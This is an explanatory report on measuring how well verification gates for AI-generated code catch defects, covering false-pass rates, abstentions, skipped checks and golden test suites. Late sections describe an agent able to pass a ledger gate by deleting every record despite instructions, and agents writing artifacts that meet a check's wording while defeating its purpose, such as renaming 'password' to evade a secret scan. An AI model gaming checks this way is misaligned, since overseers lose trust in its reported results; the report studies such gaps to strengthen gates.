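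One minus precision equals the false-pass rate only if the gate rejects exactly as many defective scripts as it passes correct ones, which would be a coincidence. For the full verifier on the 120 single-step tasks, one minus precision is about 15%, while about 76% of defective scripts passed. Someone who read the 15% as a false-pass rate would wrongly think the verifier stopped most defects.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses the term in nearly the same way. It re-examined 216 patches that had passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and rejected four, which it calls a false-positive rate of 1.85%. The denominator contains only passes, so the figure doesn't show what share of wrong patches the tests caught. The paper suggests that the rate is low because each patch starts from an almost correct program, which leaves less for the tests to catch.

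### Why production counts understate escapes

A team without labels for its released code may count the defects that turn up in use. This count is usually too low because the team never learns of some defects. A bug that affects one input in 10,000 can go unnoticed in a rarely used function for years, and people who run into it may not report it.

Other defects are found late. The DevelopSense client document calls the defect escape rate a "lagging indicator" and notes that the number of escapes is always zero until the product is released. Last week's release will therefore tend to look safer than last year's, even if the code is equally bad. A fair comparison counts each release's escapes over the same length of time in use.

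Even after someone finds a defect, it can be hard to tell where it came from. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that AI-generated code introduced. Its dashboard listed 78 such vulnerabilities between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, from 46,831 security advisories, only 24% of which came with a fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the project counts only cases that leave traces in metadata, which Claude Code always does and GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions never do. Zhao, a researcher on the project, estimates the true number at five to ten times the recorded one, but this is an informed guess. Calculating a defect rate would also require a count of the AI-generated code that was released.

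The observed escape rate falls when users miss escapes, and falls further when the team can't trace the ones they find. Suppose that users find five of the example gate's ten escapes within three months, and the team traces three of them back to AI-generated artifacts that the gate passed. The observed escape rate is then 0.3% instead of 1%. If reviewers also find all 30 defective artifacts on which the gate abstained, the team knows of 193 defective artifacts, and dividing the three traced escapes by that number gives 1.6% instead of 5%. Observed precision is 99.6% instead of 98.6%, so all three figures make the gate look better than it is.

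Studies of merged pull requests have the same attribution problem, and their results disagree. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests from AI agents and compared them with human ones in the same repositories over the same observation window. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) searched commit messages for words such as "bug", "crash" and "fix", then used the SZZ algorithm to trace each fix back to the change that had introduced the bug. It found such changes slightly more often in human pull requests than in AI ones.

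Both methods can miscount. A keyword search misses fixes whose messages lack the right word, and a later fix may respond to something other than a defect in the original change. At the company examined in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the author of an AI-labelled pull request was 5.3 percentage points more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which defects shouldn't affect. After the researchers' adjustments, the difference between the two effects was 0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra fixes seem to come from AI users being busier in general, although the researchers call the result only suggestive because they couldn't see whether a fix changed the same files.

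Follow-up counts can err in either direction, unlike a simple tally of reported defects. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that merges that later needed a fix looked nearly the same at merge time as those that didn't, so teams would struggle to find defects by checking only suspicious merges. The clearest signal was the number of commits in the merge. A random audit of released code can correct the undercount without relying on such signals.

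### Re-examining code that passed

An audit of released code measures precision directly, but not the false-pass rate, because its sample contains no rejected artifacts.

METR's review of 296 AI pull requests used the SWE-bench Verified tests as the gate and counted a patch as defective if a maintainer wouldn't merge it. Before adjustment, maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the patches that passed. METR then divided the AI rates by 0.68, the maintainers' acceptance rate for human patches, to reach its estimate of about half. For example, a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. This correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one.

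For a team that cares only whether the code works, patches that maintainers rejected for style alone aren't defective, so the tests' precision is higher than METR's figure suggests. But objections to minor flaws probably don't fully explain that figure, because METR got a similar result when it accepted any patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

The review also shows how a better generator can lower a gate's precision. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that satisfied both the tests and the maintainers barely rose, but many more patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. If "defective" means "a maintainer wouldn't merge it", those patches went from correct rejections to false passes. The newest agents in the review date from late 2025, so its percentages may not hold for current agents.

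In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) used a stricter automatic check instead of human judgement. They took 2,638 GPU kernels from a public training set, each meant to replace a specific operation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The set doesn't record correctness separately, so they treated a kernel as accepted if it had a listed speedup, which implies that it passed the source system's pipeline.

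Checkers normally allow small numerical differences between a kernel and the original, but the right tolerance is debatable. Shah and Shrestha therefore reported separately on failures that would count at any tolerance. Of the 2,638 kernels, 1,043 (39.5%) had at least one. The most common failure, found in 868 kernels, was mishandling infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined operations such as zero divided by zero). When the input contained these values and the original operation returned NaN or infinity, the kernel returned an ordinary number. Repeated runs on the same input gave different answers for 126 kernels, and 62 failed to run at all. Some kernels had more than one of these faults.

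Whether the first fault should count is debatable. In training a neural network, a NaN is a sign that something has gone wrong, and a kernel that replaces it with an ordinary number hides the problem. But the kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs. Shah and Shrestha argue that a drop-in replacement has to behave like the original. Without this check, the share of kernels that fail regardless of tolerance falls from 39.5% to 8.7%. When checks that depend on a tolerance are also counted, 62.1% of kernels fail at least one check.

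The standard test from KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels, accepted 2,472 kernels in the same collection. The test compares outputs on five random inputs of one fixed shape. The stricter verifier rejected 1,487 of the accepted kernels, or 60%, while only 14 kernels failed the standard test and passed the verifier. Judged by the stricter verifier, the standard test's precision on this collection was about 40%.

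Some of those disagreements came from errors in the verifier. The researchers traced 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 broken outright, eight wrong only under a particular tolerance, and seven outside the proper scope of the check. They chose the 31 to cover every type of failure, so these proportions don't carry over to the full set. In a second collection of 213 kernels, written directly in CUDA and marked correct by the system that produced them, 20.2% failed, not counting failures of numerical precision. Most of the failing kernels worked at the tested input size but broke at another.

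Released code can also be checked for defects with a static analyser. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) ran SonarQube on 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents in Python projects, comparing each project before and after the change. Most of the new problems were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. The paper concludes that a successful merge isn't a reliable sign of good code. A gate's measured precision would be much lower if code smells counted as defects than if only bugs did.

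## Abstention and missing verdicts

The example gate returned neither pass nor reject on 70 of its 1,000 artifacts, an abstention rate of 7%. It abstained on 40 of the 800 correct artifacts (5%) and 30 of the 200 defective ones (15%). Such a gap is common because defective code can be hard to load, run or test, so missing verdicts are rarely a random sample of the artifacts.

A gate can end without a pass or a rejection in several ways. In a considered abstention, the gate evaluates the code, but the evidence is inconclusive. In a crash or timeout, the gate produces no result, perhaps because the code loops forever or the gate's own machine runs out of memory. A check may also not apply, as when a patch without database changes reaches a check on database changes. A rejection, by contrast, means the gate has identified a reason to keep the code out. A developer may see the same blocked release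 in every case, but a rejection calls for a change to the code, while a crash may only need a second run.

How a team records the 70 missing verdicts changes most of the gate's rates:

| Treatment of abstentions | Recall | False-pass rate | False-reject rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate category | 90.0% | 10/200 = 5.0% | 5.0% | 98.6% |
| Dropped from the data | 94.7% | 10/170 = 5.9% | 5.3% | 98.6% |
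| Recorded as passes | 95.0% | 40/200 = 20.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| Recorded as rejections | 90.0% | 10/200 = 5.0% | 10.0% | 98.6% |

Which row applies depends on what happens to the undecided code. If it goes into use, the system's false-pass rate is 20%, regardless of how those verdicts are logged. If a person reviews it first, 20% is higher than the share of defective code the gate lets through.

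Dropping the abstentions matters little here because there are few of them. But suppose a gate abstained on 190 of the 200 defective artifacts and passed the other ten. Its false-pass rate would be 5% over all defective artifacts and 100% over those it decided. Anyone who saw only the 5% would think the gate could recognise a defect, although it rejected none of the defective artifacts.

### Skipped checks recorded as passes

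*Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) reports that a deployed system recorded skipped checks as passes. The system used an AI agent to build interactive programs from users' requests. Automatic static checks read each build's source code, and runtime checks loaded the build in a browser and probed it. Xu examined which of 13 checks were good enough to block a release.

Xu labelled a build broken if the system's AI judge had failed it or a user had reported that it didn't work. Xu labelled it acceptable if it had passed the judge, gone out to users and drawn no complaint. Xu tested the runtime checks on 550 builds (235 broken) and the static checks on 350 (175 broken). Each check's score was its recall, meaning the share of broken builds that set off an alarm, minus the share of acceptable builds that did. A useless check therefore scores about zero.

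With 13 checks, one or two could look useful by chance, so Xu applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. Two checks met the stricter standard. The better one, which looked for script errors, flagged 63 of 235 broken builds and 15 of 315 acceptable ones, a difference of 22 points. Used alone as a gate, it would pass 95% of acceptable builds (its recall) and 73% of broken ones (its false-pass rate). The other, a static check on metadata, had a difference of about 17 points.

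Two more checks showed differences that were not significant after the correction, and one of these two raised alarms more often on acceptable builds than on broken ones. The remaining nine showed no detectable difference. Three of the nine raised an alarm on at least 96% of both broken and acceptable builds, three did so on a similar minority of each, and three never raised an alarm.

Every runtime check except the one for script errors skipped 40 of the 550 builds, and 39 of those 40 were broken. Three other runs showed the same pattern. Over all four runs, the system skipped 144 of 895 broken builds (16%) and 1 of 972 acceptable ones, each time because it classified the build as unsafe to probe. The runs may share some builds, so the totals may count some builds more than once, but each run skipped 15.6–16.6% of its broken builds.

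A check that is skipped on 16% of the broken builds can catch at most about 84% of them. Because the system recorded each skip as a pass, any such check had a false-pass rate of at least about 16%, however good its logic. The script-error check avoided this limit because it monitored the page as it loaded instead of testing it afterwards.

The skips separated broken builds from acceptable ones better than the skipped checks did. Rejecting every build considered unsafe to probe would have caught 39 of the 235 broken builds and wrongly rejected 1 of the 315 acceptable ones, a gap of about 16 percentage points between the two rates. The gap for the best of the four skipped checks was about 2 points.

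Recording skips as passes also distorted the measured performance of the checks. With skips counted as passes, one check that tried out a build's controls flagged 21% of broken builds and 23% of acceptable ones, slightly worse than chance. Among the builds on which it ran, it flagged 26% of broken ones and 23% of acceptable ones, slightly better than chance. Both differences are small enough to be noise.

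Some checks ran but missed what they were built to find. Xu tested a blank-screen detector on 90 builds that people had labelled blank, and it found none of them. The detector sampled a sparse grid of points and flagged a screen only if nearly all of them had the same colour. A looser cutoff wouldn't have helped much, because the detector roughly measures average brightness, which differed little between blank and normal screens. The best cutoff on brightness flagged 84% of the blank screens but also 66% of the normal ones.

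If a log contains only "pass", readers can't tell this failure from a skipped check. Xu recommends recording whether the check raised an alarm, ran without raising one, or did not run. Rejections need better records too, since 32.5% of the AI judge's rejections listed no issue, leaving whoever handled them nothing to investigate.

The 84% ceiling comes from one system over a short period, and the labels depend partly on the AI judge and on whether users complained. The mechanism is probably more general, because when a check has to run the code, the most badly broken artifacts can be the first to end up without a verdict.

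### Choosing when to abstain

In selective prediction, a model gives each case a confidence score and abstains when the score falls below a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides, and its selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. The example gate's coverage is 93%. It made 50 errors in 930 decisions (10 false passes and 40 false rejections), so its selective risk is 5.4%.

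The invented AI reviewer from the discussion of cutoffs shows how the two quantities move together. Of the artifacts that it scored at 95 or more out of 100, 480 of 482 were correct. The figures were 240 of 248 for scores of 80–94, 56 of 106 for scores of 50–79, and 24 of 164 for lower scores. Suppose that it passes scores of 50 or more and rejects the rest, but may abstain on the groups about which it is least sure:

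| Scores on which it decides | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95 and over | 48.2% | 2 | 0.4% |
| 80 and over | 73.0% | 10 | 1.4% |
| 80 and over, or below 50 | 89.4% | 34 | 3.8% |
| All | 100% | 84 | 8.4% |

A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. It allows a fair comparison between two gates, since almost any gate can look accurate if it decides only the easy cases. In this example, the last 106 artifacts add 50 errors, so the reviewer's verdicts on them are little better than chance. However, the curve treats both kinds of error alike. Of the 34 errors at 89.4% coverage, only ten are defective artifacts that passed.

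Chow's rule takes costs into account. C. K. Chow developed it for machines that read printed characters, and it extends easily to errors with different costs. Let q be the probability that an artifact is correct. Let a be the cost of passing a defective artifact, b the cost of rejecting a correct one, and c the cost of abstaining. A pass then costs (1 − q)a on average, a rejection costs qb, and an abstention costs c. Abstaining is cheapest when

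c/b < q < 1 − c/a

Suppose a human review costs 1 unit, a false rejection 4 and an escaped defect 20. The gate should then abstain whenever q, the probability that the artifact is correct, is between 25% and 95%. The reviewer should pass scores of 80 and over, reject scores below 50, and abstain on the 106 artifacts in between, 53% of which are correct. If an escaped defect cost 50 units, the upper limit would rise to 98%, and the reviewer should also abstain on the 248 artifacts that scored 80–94, 97% of which are correct.

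The cost of abstaining matters just as much, and it rises when human reviewers are overloaded. If a review cost 3 units and an escaped defect 20, abstaining would be cheapest only between 75% and 85%. None of the four groups is in that range, and rejecting all 106 doubtful cases would be cheapest.

The rule requires q to be an accurate probability, which an AI reviewer's score may not be. A crash or a skipped check produces no score, but q can be estimated from past records. At the skip rates Xu measured, if 10% of all builds were broken, about 95% of skipped builds would be broken. Under the first set of costs, rejecting those builds would cost less than having a person review them. The 95% figure is rough because it depends on a single acceptable build that was skipped.

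### A guarantee for the code that gets through

*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) describes a way to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. A threshold chosen by trying a few and keeping one that looks safe may look safe only by luck. The paper's system returns a generated program if its score reaches the threshold and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never rejects, so coverage here means the share of programs it returns. The guarantee limits the share of returned programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision.

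The method starts with a calibration set of programming problems that have reference solutions. A fuzzer runs each reference solution on many automatically varied inputs and records the outputs. The researchers then run the model's program on the same inputs and count it as correct if the results give strong evidence that it would pass at least 65% of such tests.

The method then scores each program, by default using the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong programs among those that score at or above it. From that count, it computes a cautious upper estimate of the true share of wrong programs, to allow for sampling error, and adds 5 percentage points for possible labelling errors. It picks the lowest threshold at which the total stays within a target, such as 30%.

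With the default settings, there is at least a 90% probability that the true share of wrong programs among those returned is no higher than the method's final bound. That bound is higher than the target when the score is too poor to meet the target at any threshold, as happened with the older model CodeLlama. In that case, the method returns the lowest bound it can find.

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration problems and future problems are independent draws from the same distribution. It can fail when users start asking for a different kind of program. It covers only the average over all returned programs, so a developer can't use it to judge how likely a particular program is to be wrong.

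Jeong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on four sets of Python problems, using tests from the fuzzer:

| Problems | Target | Wrong without abstention | Wrong among those returned | Share returned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

On MBPP and Mercury, GPT-4o met the target without help, so the method returned nearly everything. Only APPS really tested the method, and the averages there imply a recall of about 46% and a false-pass rate of about 18%. It therefore withheld more than half of the correct programs to halve the share of wrong ones.

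On HumanEval, GPT-4o was already well under the target, but the method still withheld 84% of its programs. This is probably because HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the method had to make a large allowance for chance. With a smaller calibration set, it must withhold more programs to give this kind of guarantee.

The 65% standard seems to have made little difference on APPS, even though it can count a program that fails a third of its tests as correct. By pass@1, a common measure that gives no credit for partly correct programs, 22.7% of the returned programs were wrong, compared with 22.4% under the 65% standard.

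Simply keeping the highest-scoring half of the APPS programs also gave an average error rate below 30%, at 29.1%. But the rate varied by about 1.4 points between random splits of the data, so it probably exceeded 30% in many of them, which the guarantee is meant to prevent.

Improving the score helps more than refining the threshold. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Jeong and colleagues combined the log-probability with the share of separate tests that each program passed. On MBPP, this reduced the share of wrong programs among those returned from 49.1% to 14.5%, while the system returned 57.6% of all programs. However, the tests came from a fuzzer that needed the reference solution to produce them.

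### Agreement between samples

A team without a reference solution can ask the model for many programs and check whether their outputs agree. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku write 50 programs each for every task. GPT-4o also wrote test inputs, but no expected outputs. The researchers ran every program on every input and grouped those whose outputs matched exactly. If the largest group held a large enough share of the programs, the system returned a program from that group. Otherwise, it abstained.

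The method assumes that correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder programming problems, the share of returned answers that were wrong fell from about 65% to 2%. At a stricter threshold, the researchers observed no wrong answers, but the system answered only 15.6% of the tasks.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe also guarantee a limit on the chance that a behaviour the models produce only occasionally will reach the threshold by luck, but not on the share of wrong programs. For example, if half the programs the models might write behave in a certain way, the chance that at least 70 out of 100 samples will do so is below about 0.0003. If a model misreads the task in the same way every time, it will produce a large group of wrong programs, and more samples will only add to the apparent evidence that they are correct. The researchers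 found that the few remaining errors were of this kind. They also exclude tasks with several acceptable outputs, because correct programs can disagree on them.

How a gate tests whether programs agree affects how often it abstains. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, compare programs by symbolic execution, which tracks the conditions and calculations along each path through a program instead of running it on particular inputs. This can expose differences that a few test inputs would miss. But Ravuri and Amarasinghe point out that it can also put two programs in different groups when they compute the same answers in different ways, which lowers the measured agreement and causes needless abstentions. Sharma and David report that their abstention rule reduced wrong outputs to near zero, but they describe the correlation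 between uncertainty and correctness as strong in their abstract and weak in their introduction.

Bad test inputs can also make correct programs disagree. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. On a negative input, one correct program may report an error, another may return 0 and a third may never stop. Before measuring agreement, the paper's method therefore discards test inputs that make many programs fail or give widely varying outputs.

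Zhou and colleagues decide whether the model should attempt a task, rather than whether a particular program is correct. They define the risk of attempting a task as the probability that three sampled programs are all wrong, and limit it to 20% by default. They estimate this risk at many thresholds using calibration tasks with trusted tests, then apply multiple hypothesis testing to keep only the thresholds with strong evidence that the risk is within the limit. The default limit is loose for a gate that releases one program, because if each program independently has a 58% chance of being wrong, all three are wrong about 20% of the time, and the model may still attempt the task.

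The limit also has a different denominator from that of Jeong and colleagues. It applies to the average risk over all tasks, with refused tasks counted as zero risk. If the system refused half of its tasks, a 20% limit would allow an average risk of 40% on the tasks it attempted. This makes the limit closer to an escape rate than to one minus precision. The paper also states the guarantee as if it held for each task, but its statistical framework controls only the average. Like the guarantee from Jeong and colleagues, this one assumes that calibration tasks and future tasks come from the same distribution.

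On MBPP with the model Qwen2.5-Coder, the agreement-based rule met the 20% limit while refusing about 30% of tasks. A rule based on perplexity, which measures how improbable the generated text is under the model's own probabilities, had to refuse over 80%. On HumanEval, between 61% and 92% of the refusals were justified, depending on the model, and the model could have handled the rest.

Zhou and colleagues then calibrated on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, and concluded that performance did not decline significantly. That holds for three of the four models, but for Qwen2.5-Coder the share of refusals that were justified fell from 73% to 41%. All of these studies used models that are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

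### Where abstentions go

A team can send undecided artifacts to a person, run a further check on them or apply a default verdict. In the example, passing them all would release 30 more defective artifacts, and rejecting them all would block 40 more correct ones.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade in which each stage handles the patches that earlier stages left undecided. The first stage rejects patches that change no code, and the second rejects patches that introduce errors a static analyser can find. In the third, a language model writes a test that must fail on the original program. The cascade accepts the patch if the test passes on the patched program and rejects it if the test still fails. Any patch still undecided goes to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, which votes five times. If the votes produce no clear decision, the cascade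 abstains.

The researchers ran the cascade on 121 patches by GPT-5.4, of which the benchmarks' official tests marked 89 as defective. The cascade had no access to those tests. It gave a verdict on 89% of the patches and rejected 76% of the defective ones, but it also rejected 21 of the 32 correct ones (66%).

The small reviewer caused 19 of those 21 false rejections. Without it, the cascade would have abstained on 85 patches (70%). The reviewer cut the abstention rate to 11% but wrongly rejected most of the correct patches. It also caught at least half of the 68 defective patches that the cascade rejected, so a team that cared only about blocking defects might still want it.

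Even the cascade's passes were unreliable. The reported rates imply that it accepted about 4 of the 32 correct patches and 15 of the 89 defective ones, a recall of 13% and a false-pass rate of 17%. The false-pass rate may be slightly too high, because Guo and colleagues count unreadable reviewer outputs as wrong decisions rather than abstentions. On 59 patches by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cascade did better, with a recall of 20% and a false-pass rate of 7%, but it accepted only about six patches.

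How abstentions are counted affects the results here too. With abstentions in the denominators, the cascade rejected 76% of GPT-5.4's defective patches and 66% of its correct ones, so it seems to have some ability to tell them apart. Among the patches it decided, it rejected 82% of the defective ones and 84% of the correct ones. The apparent ability came from abstaining on 22% of the correct patches and only 7% of the defective ones, the opposite of the pattern Xu found.

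The alternatives that made fewer errors abstained more, on 25–66% of the patches. On patches that both decided, the cascade was not significantly more accurate than a reviewer given an organised summary of the evidence. The cascade decided more often, but so many of the extra decisions were wrong that this is a doubtful advantage.

Better evidence can reduce abstention without this drawback. On a separate set of 61 correct patches, GPT-4.1 abstained on 40 when given organised but unchecked notes, and accepted all 61 when given the official test results. A deployed gate wouldn't have those results, but the comparison shows that the reviewer was abstaining because it lacked evidence.

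Other abstentions occur on submissions that don't need a reviewer. When GPT-4.1 saw only the patches, it abstained on 126 of 137 submissions that contained no code changes, which the first stage of the cascade rejects automatically. Crashes can also lead a reviewer to reject correct patches. During development, an execution error unrelated to the patches caused the reviewer to reject four of five correct ones, so the final cascade counts an error against a patch only if the patch caused it.

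Patches that still failed a generated test were defective 82% of the time, but patches that passed were correct only 30% of the time. A cascade that rejected patches on a failure and treated a pass as undecided would abstain more often, but it would no longer release patches just because they passed one weak test.

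## Building a golden suite

A golden suite needs defective artifacts to measure a gate's false-pass rate and correct ones to measure its recall. The correct artifacts must include different valid solutions to the same task. If they included only the reference solution, a gate that rejected everything else would have a measured recall of 100%.

Many collections of coding tasks have this gap. A task from GitHub usually qualifies if its tests fail on the original code and pass on the reference fix. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for correct fixes that such tests reject in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined each check in the tests. If either flagged a check as possibly too strict, AI agents wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed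 from the reference on that detail, then ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected a patch that at least one of the models judged to be a reasonable reading of the description.

One of these tasks required a particular error when someone removes a permission that doesn't exist. The test also required the exact wording of the error message, which the description didn't give. A small model solved the task in none of eight attempts. After the researchers added the wording to the description, the model succeeded in seven of eight.

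A team can get another valid solution by having someone solve the task without seeing the reference. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, did this in a system that turns developers' sessions with coding agents into tasks with tests. The tests had to reject broken versions of the reference solution, each of which violated one requirement. An AI agent then attempted the task from its description and the codebase, and the author of the tests revised them if they had misjudged the attempt. For 30 tasks whose tests changed in this process, the reported rates correspond to these counts:

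| Model that wrote the patches | Tests | Correct patches rejected | Defective patches passed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6-terra | First draft | 34 of 50 | 3 of 37 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Final | 17 of 50 | 9 of 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | First draft | 38 of 47 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | Final | 23 of 47 | 12 of 40 |

The correct patches show how often the first drafts rejected good code, and the defective patches show how much more bad code passed once the drafts were loosened. A single AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, decided which patches were correct, so any mistakes it made would also make the counts wrong.

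Asking a gate's developers where it is too strict will probably work less well. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six faults by reading their own gates and trying inputs by hand. The gates' documentation mentioned three of the four faults that made them too lenient, but neither of the two that made them too strict. Six faults are too few to prove much, but a developer who had thought of a valid input would probably have made the gate accept it.

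### Four sources of defects

Error seeding, an idea associated with Harlan Mills at IBM in the early 1970s, estimates how many bugs remain in a program by planting known ones and counting how many testers find. Suppose someone plants 20 bugs, and testers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If planted and real bugs are equally easy to find, those 30 are about three quarters of all the real ones, so about ten remain.

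Mutation testing, which dates from 1978, measures the tests instead. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and runs the tests on every copy. If every change introduces a defect, the share of copies that pass is the tests' false-pass rate for defects of that kind. The accuracy of both methods depends on how closely the planted defects resemble real ones, and the same is true of a golden suite.

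Hand-written bugs can be subtle and specific to a product. For example, someone who knows a billing system can write a version that rounds each item instead of the total. But these bugs are limited to mistakes their author can imagine. If the author also developed the gate, the bugs mostly test whether it catches mistakes the author already had in mind. It is better to have the bugs written by someone who knows the requirements but hasn't seen the gate.

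Mechanical mutations are easy to produce and require no knowledge of the gate. They represent small slips and missing content, but not misunderstandings of what the code is for. They also tend to miss inconsistencies between files, because each mutation usually edits one file. For this reason, Bhardwaj and colleagues left a task that required every module to have a test out of their mechanical suite. Defects that AI agents wrote for the same task exposed four faults in its gate. For example, the gate had accepted a test that imported nothing and checked nothing.

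Past incidents supply real defects that mattered to someone, and these can involve odd data or interactions between systems that nobody would have thought to plant. They leave out defects that nobody noticed or traced to their source, and they reflect older code and older generators. They are also a poor way to estimate the false-pass rate of the gate that let them through. Its rate on them was 100% at the time and may be 0% after repairs, and neither figure is much help in predicting how often it will pass new defects. Past incidents work better for checking that old faults haven't returned, or for testing a new gate whose developers haven't seen them.

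A company's records may also yield fewer usable cases than expected. Lu, Zeng and colleagues got 56 tasks from 375 sessions in one company's codebase, and 32 of the tasks were bug fixes. Each bug fix can supply a defective artifact (the code before the fix) and a correct one (the code after it).

The generator's own past failures are the closest match to the failures the gate will need to catch. However, a suite built from them omits kinds of failure that haven't happened yet, and it goes out of date when the generator changes. The team also has to sample the failures from everything the generator submits. If it collects only failures that the current gate caught, that gate will have a false-pass rate of zero on them.

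*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong programs from language models with wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The models' errors clustered tightly, while the human errors were spread out. Test suites built mainly from model output often missed the human bugs. A gate that checks only AI-written code may not need to catch every human mistake. But because model errors cluster, 100 failures from one model may be repeats of a few mistakes, which a different model might not make. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may fail in other ways.

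A team that combines several sources should report a false-pass rate for each one, because a single average would depend on how many cases came from each source.

### A suite made without access to the gate

The main experiment in *Bounded Loops* used a catalogue of 69 tasks for AI agents, each with its own gate. Only 19 of the 78 files available for mutation were Python. Most of the rest were structured data or documents, including ledgers, contracts and lists of software dependencies. The results therefore apply more to gates for agents' work in general than to gates for code.

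Bhardwaj and colleagues started from artifacts that an agent had produced and a gate had accepted. For 57 of the tasks, a program made three defective versions of the file, one empty, one filled with blank space and one containing filler text, for a total of 171 defective artifacts. Other edits, which broke no requirement, produced 62 correct artifacts.

The type of edit determined each label in advance, but the program could still have tailored its edits to the gates. To prevent this, the researchers wrote a check that reads the program's source code and stops the build if the program imports a gate, reads a gate's source, treats a named task differently or starts another program. This blocks the obvious ways for the program to get information about a gate, but what its developers remember about the gates could still influence how they write it.

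Every starting file had already passed its gate, so the correct half contains only variants of solutions that the gates accepted. It can't show how the gates would treat a very different valid solution.

Five AI agents wrote another 38 defective artifacts for ten tasks. They saw each task's instructions, description and accepted artifact, but not the gate. They had to satisfy the requirement's wording while defeating its purpose. One edit renamed `password` to `passwd` to evade a scan for secrets, and another pinned a dependency to a version that had never been released. Others kept a contract's required heading but negated the obligation under it. The 38 artifacts exposed 16 gate faults.

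Before repairs, the suite uncovered 47 faults in gates that had passed review and shipped. In 20 cases a gate passed a defective artifact, and in another 14 a gate still did so after a partial fix. Two gates rejected correct artifacts. In the other 11 cases, a gate reported that it couldn't run when it should have rejected the artifact. After repairs, the gates passed none of the 209 defective artifacts and rejected none of the 62 correct ones.

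At one stage, the false-pass rate looked perfect because the calculation left out cases that came back as "could not run". These made up 84 of the 233 mechanical cases, because 24 gates gave that answer for empty or malformed files. Seven tasks produced only errors. Earlier, the measuring software had recognised just one type of gate, so it covered only 34 of the 57 tasks and didn't list the others as missing. Comparing the number of cases submitted with the number of verdicts returned would have revealed both problems.

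### Vacuous passes

One gate checked a ledger that an agent was supposed to repair. It required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so the agent could pass by deleting every record. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions.

This is a vacuous pass, meaning the gate's condition holds only because the thing it should examine is absent. The term comes from model checking, an automatic way of verifying systems, where researchers have studied the problem since at least 2001. Bhardwaj and colleagues call all 47 of their gate faults vacuous, but the term can't apply to the two gates that rejected correct work, and it fits poorly for the 11 that reported they couldn't run.

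A gate can also find nothing to check because its own search is too narrow. One gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, so it missed any citation to a report that wasn't on the list. It passed a document with an invented citation because it had found no citations to check.

Reviewers tend to miss such faults because each condition is sensible on its own. Software tests can have the same fault if all their checks are inside a loop over a list that may be empty. The researchers found 14 such tests among the 2,811 test functions for their own system. Three were security tests, including one to check that no tool accepts a file path. That test still passed after they disabled tool registration, which left it with no tools to check.

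A gate can prevent vacuous passes by confirming that the expected content exists before it checks anything else. The ledger gate now also requires every original transaction to be present, so it rejects a ledger with even one row deleted. A golden suite can test for vacuous passes with empty files, functions without bodies and tests without assertions.

### Fresh defects after the repairs

Bhardwaj and colleagues found no false passes in 209 cases after repairing the gates on the cases that had exposed their faults. The result therefore shows mainly that those cases expose no further faults. Even a fresh suite of that size couldn't establish a false-pass rate of exactly zero.

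The researchers then froze the gates and tried new kinds of edit. Their original edits had destroyed a file's structure along with its content, while the new ones kept the structure but left required fields with empty values, headings with no text below them, or Python functions that do nothing. After corrections to the labels, the gates passed 14 of 60 defective artifacts, or 23.3%.

Ten of the 14 were vacuous passes on emptied collections. Three more occurred because the researchers had earlier fixed a gate that accepted a document with all the right headings and no text, but hadn't fixed three similar gates. The original suite couldn't reveal this because its edits removed the headings as well as the text.

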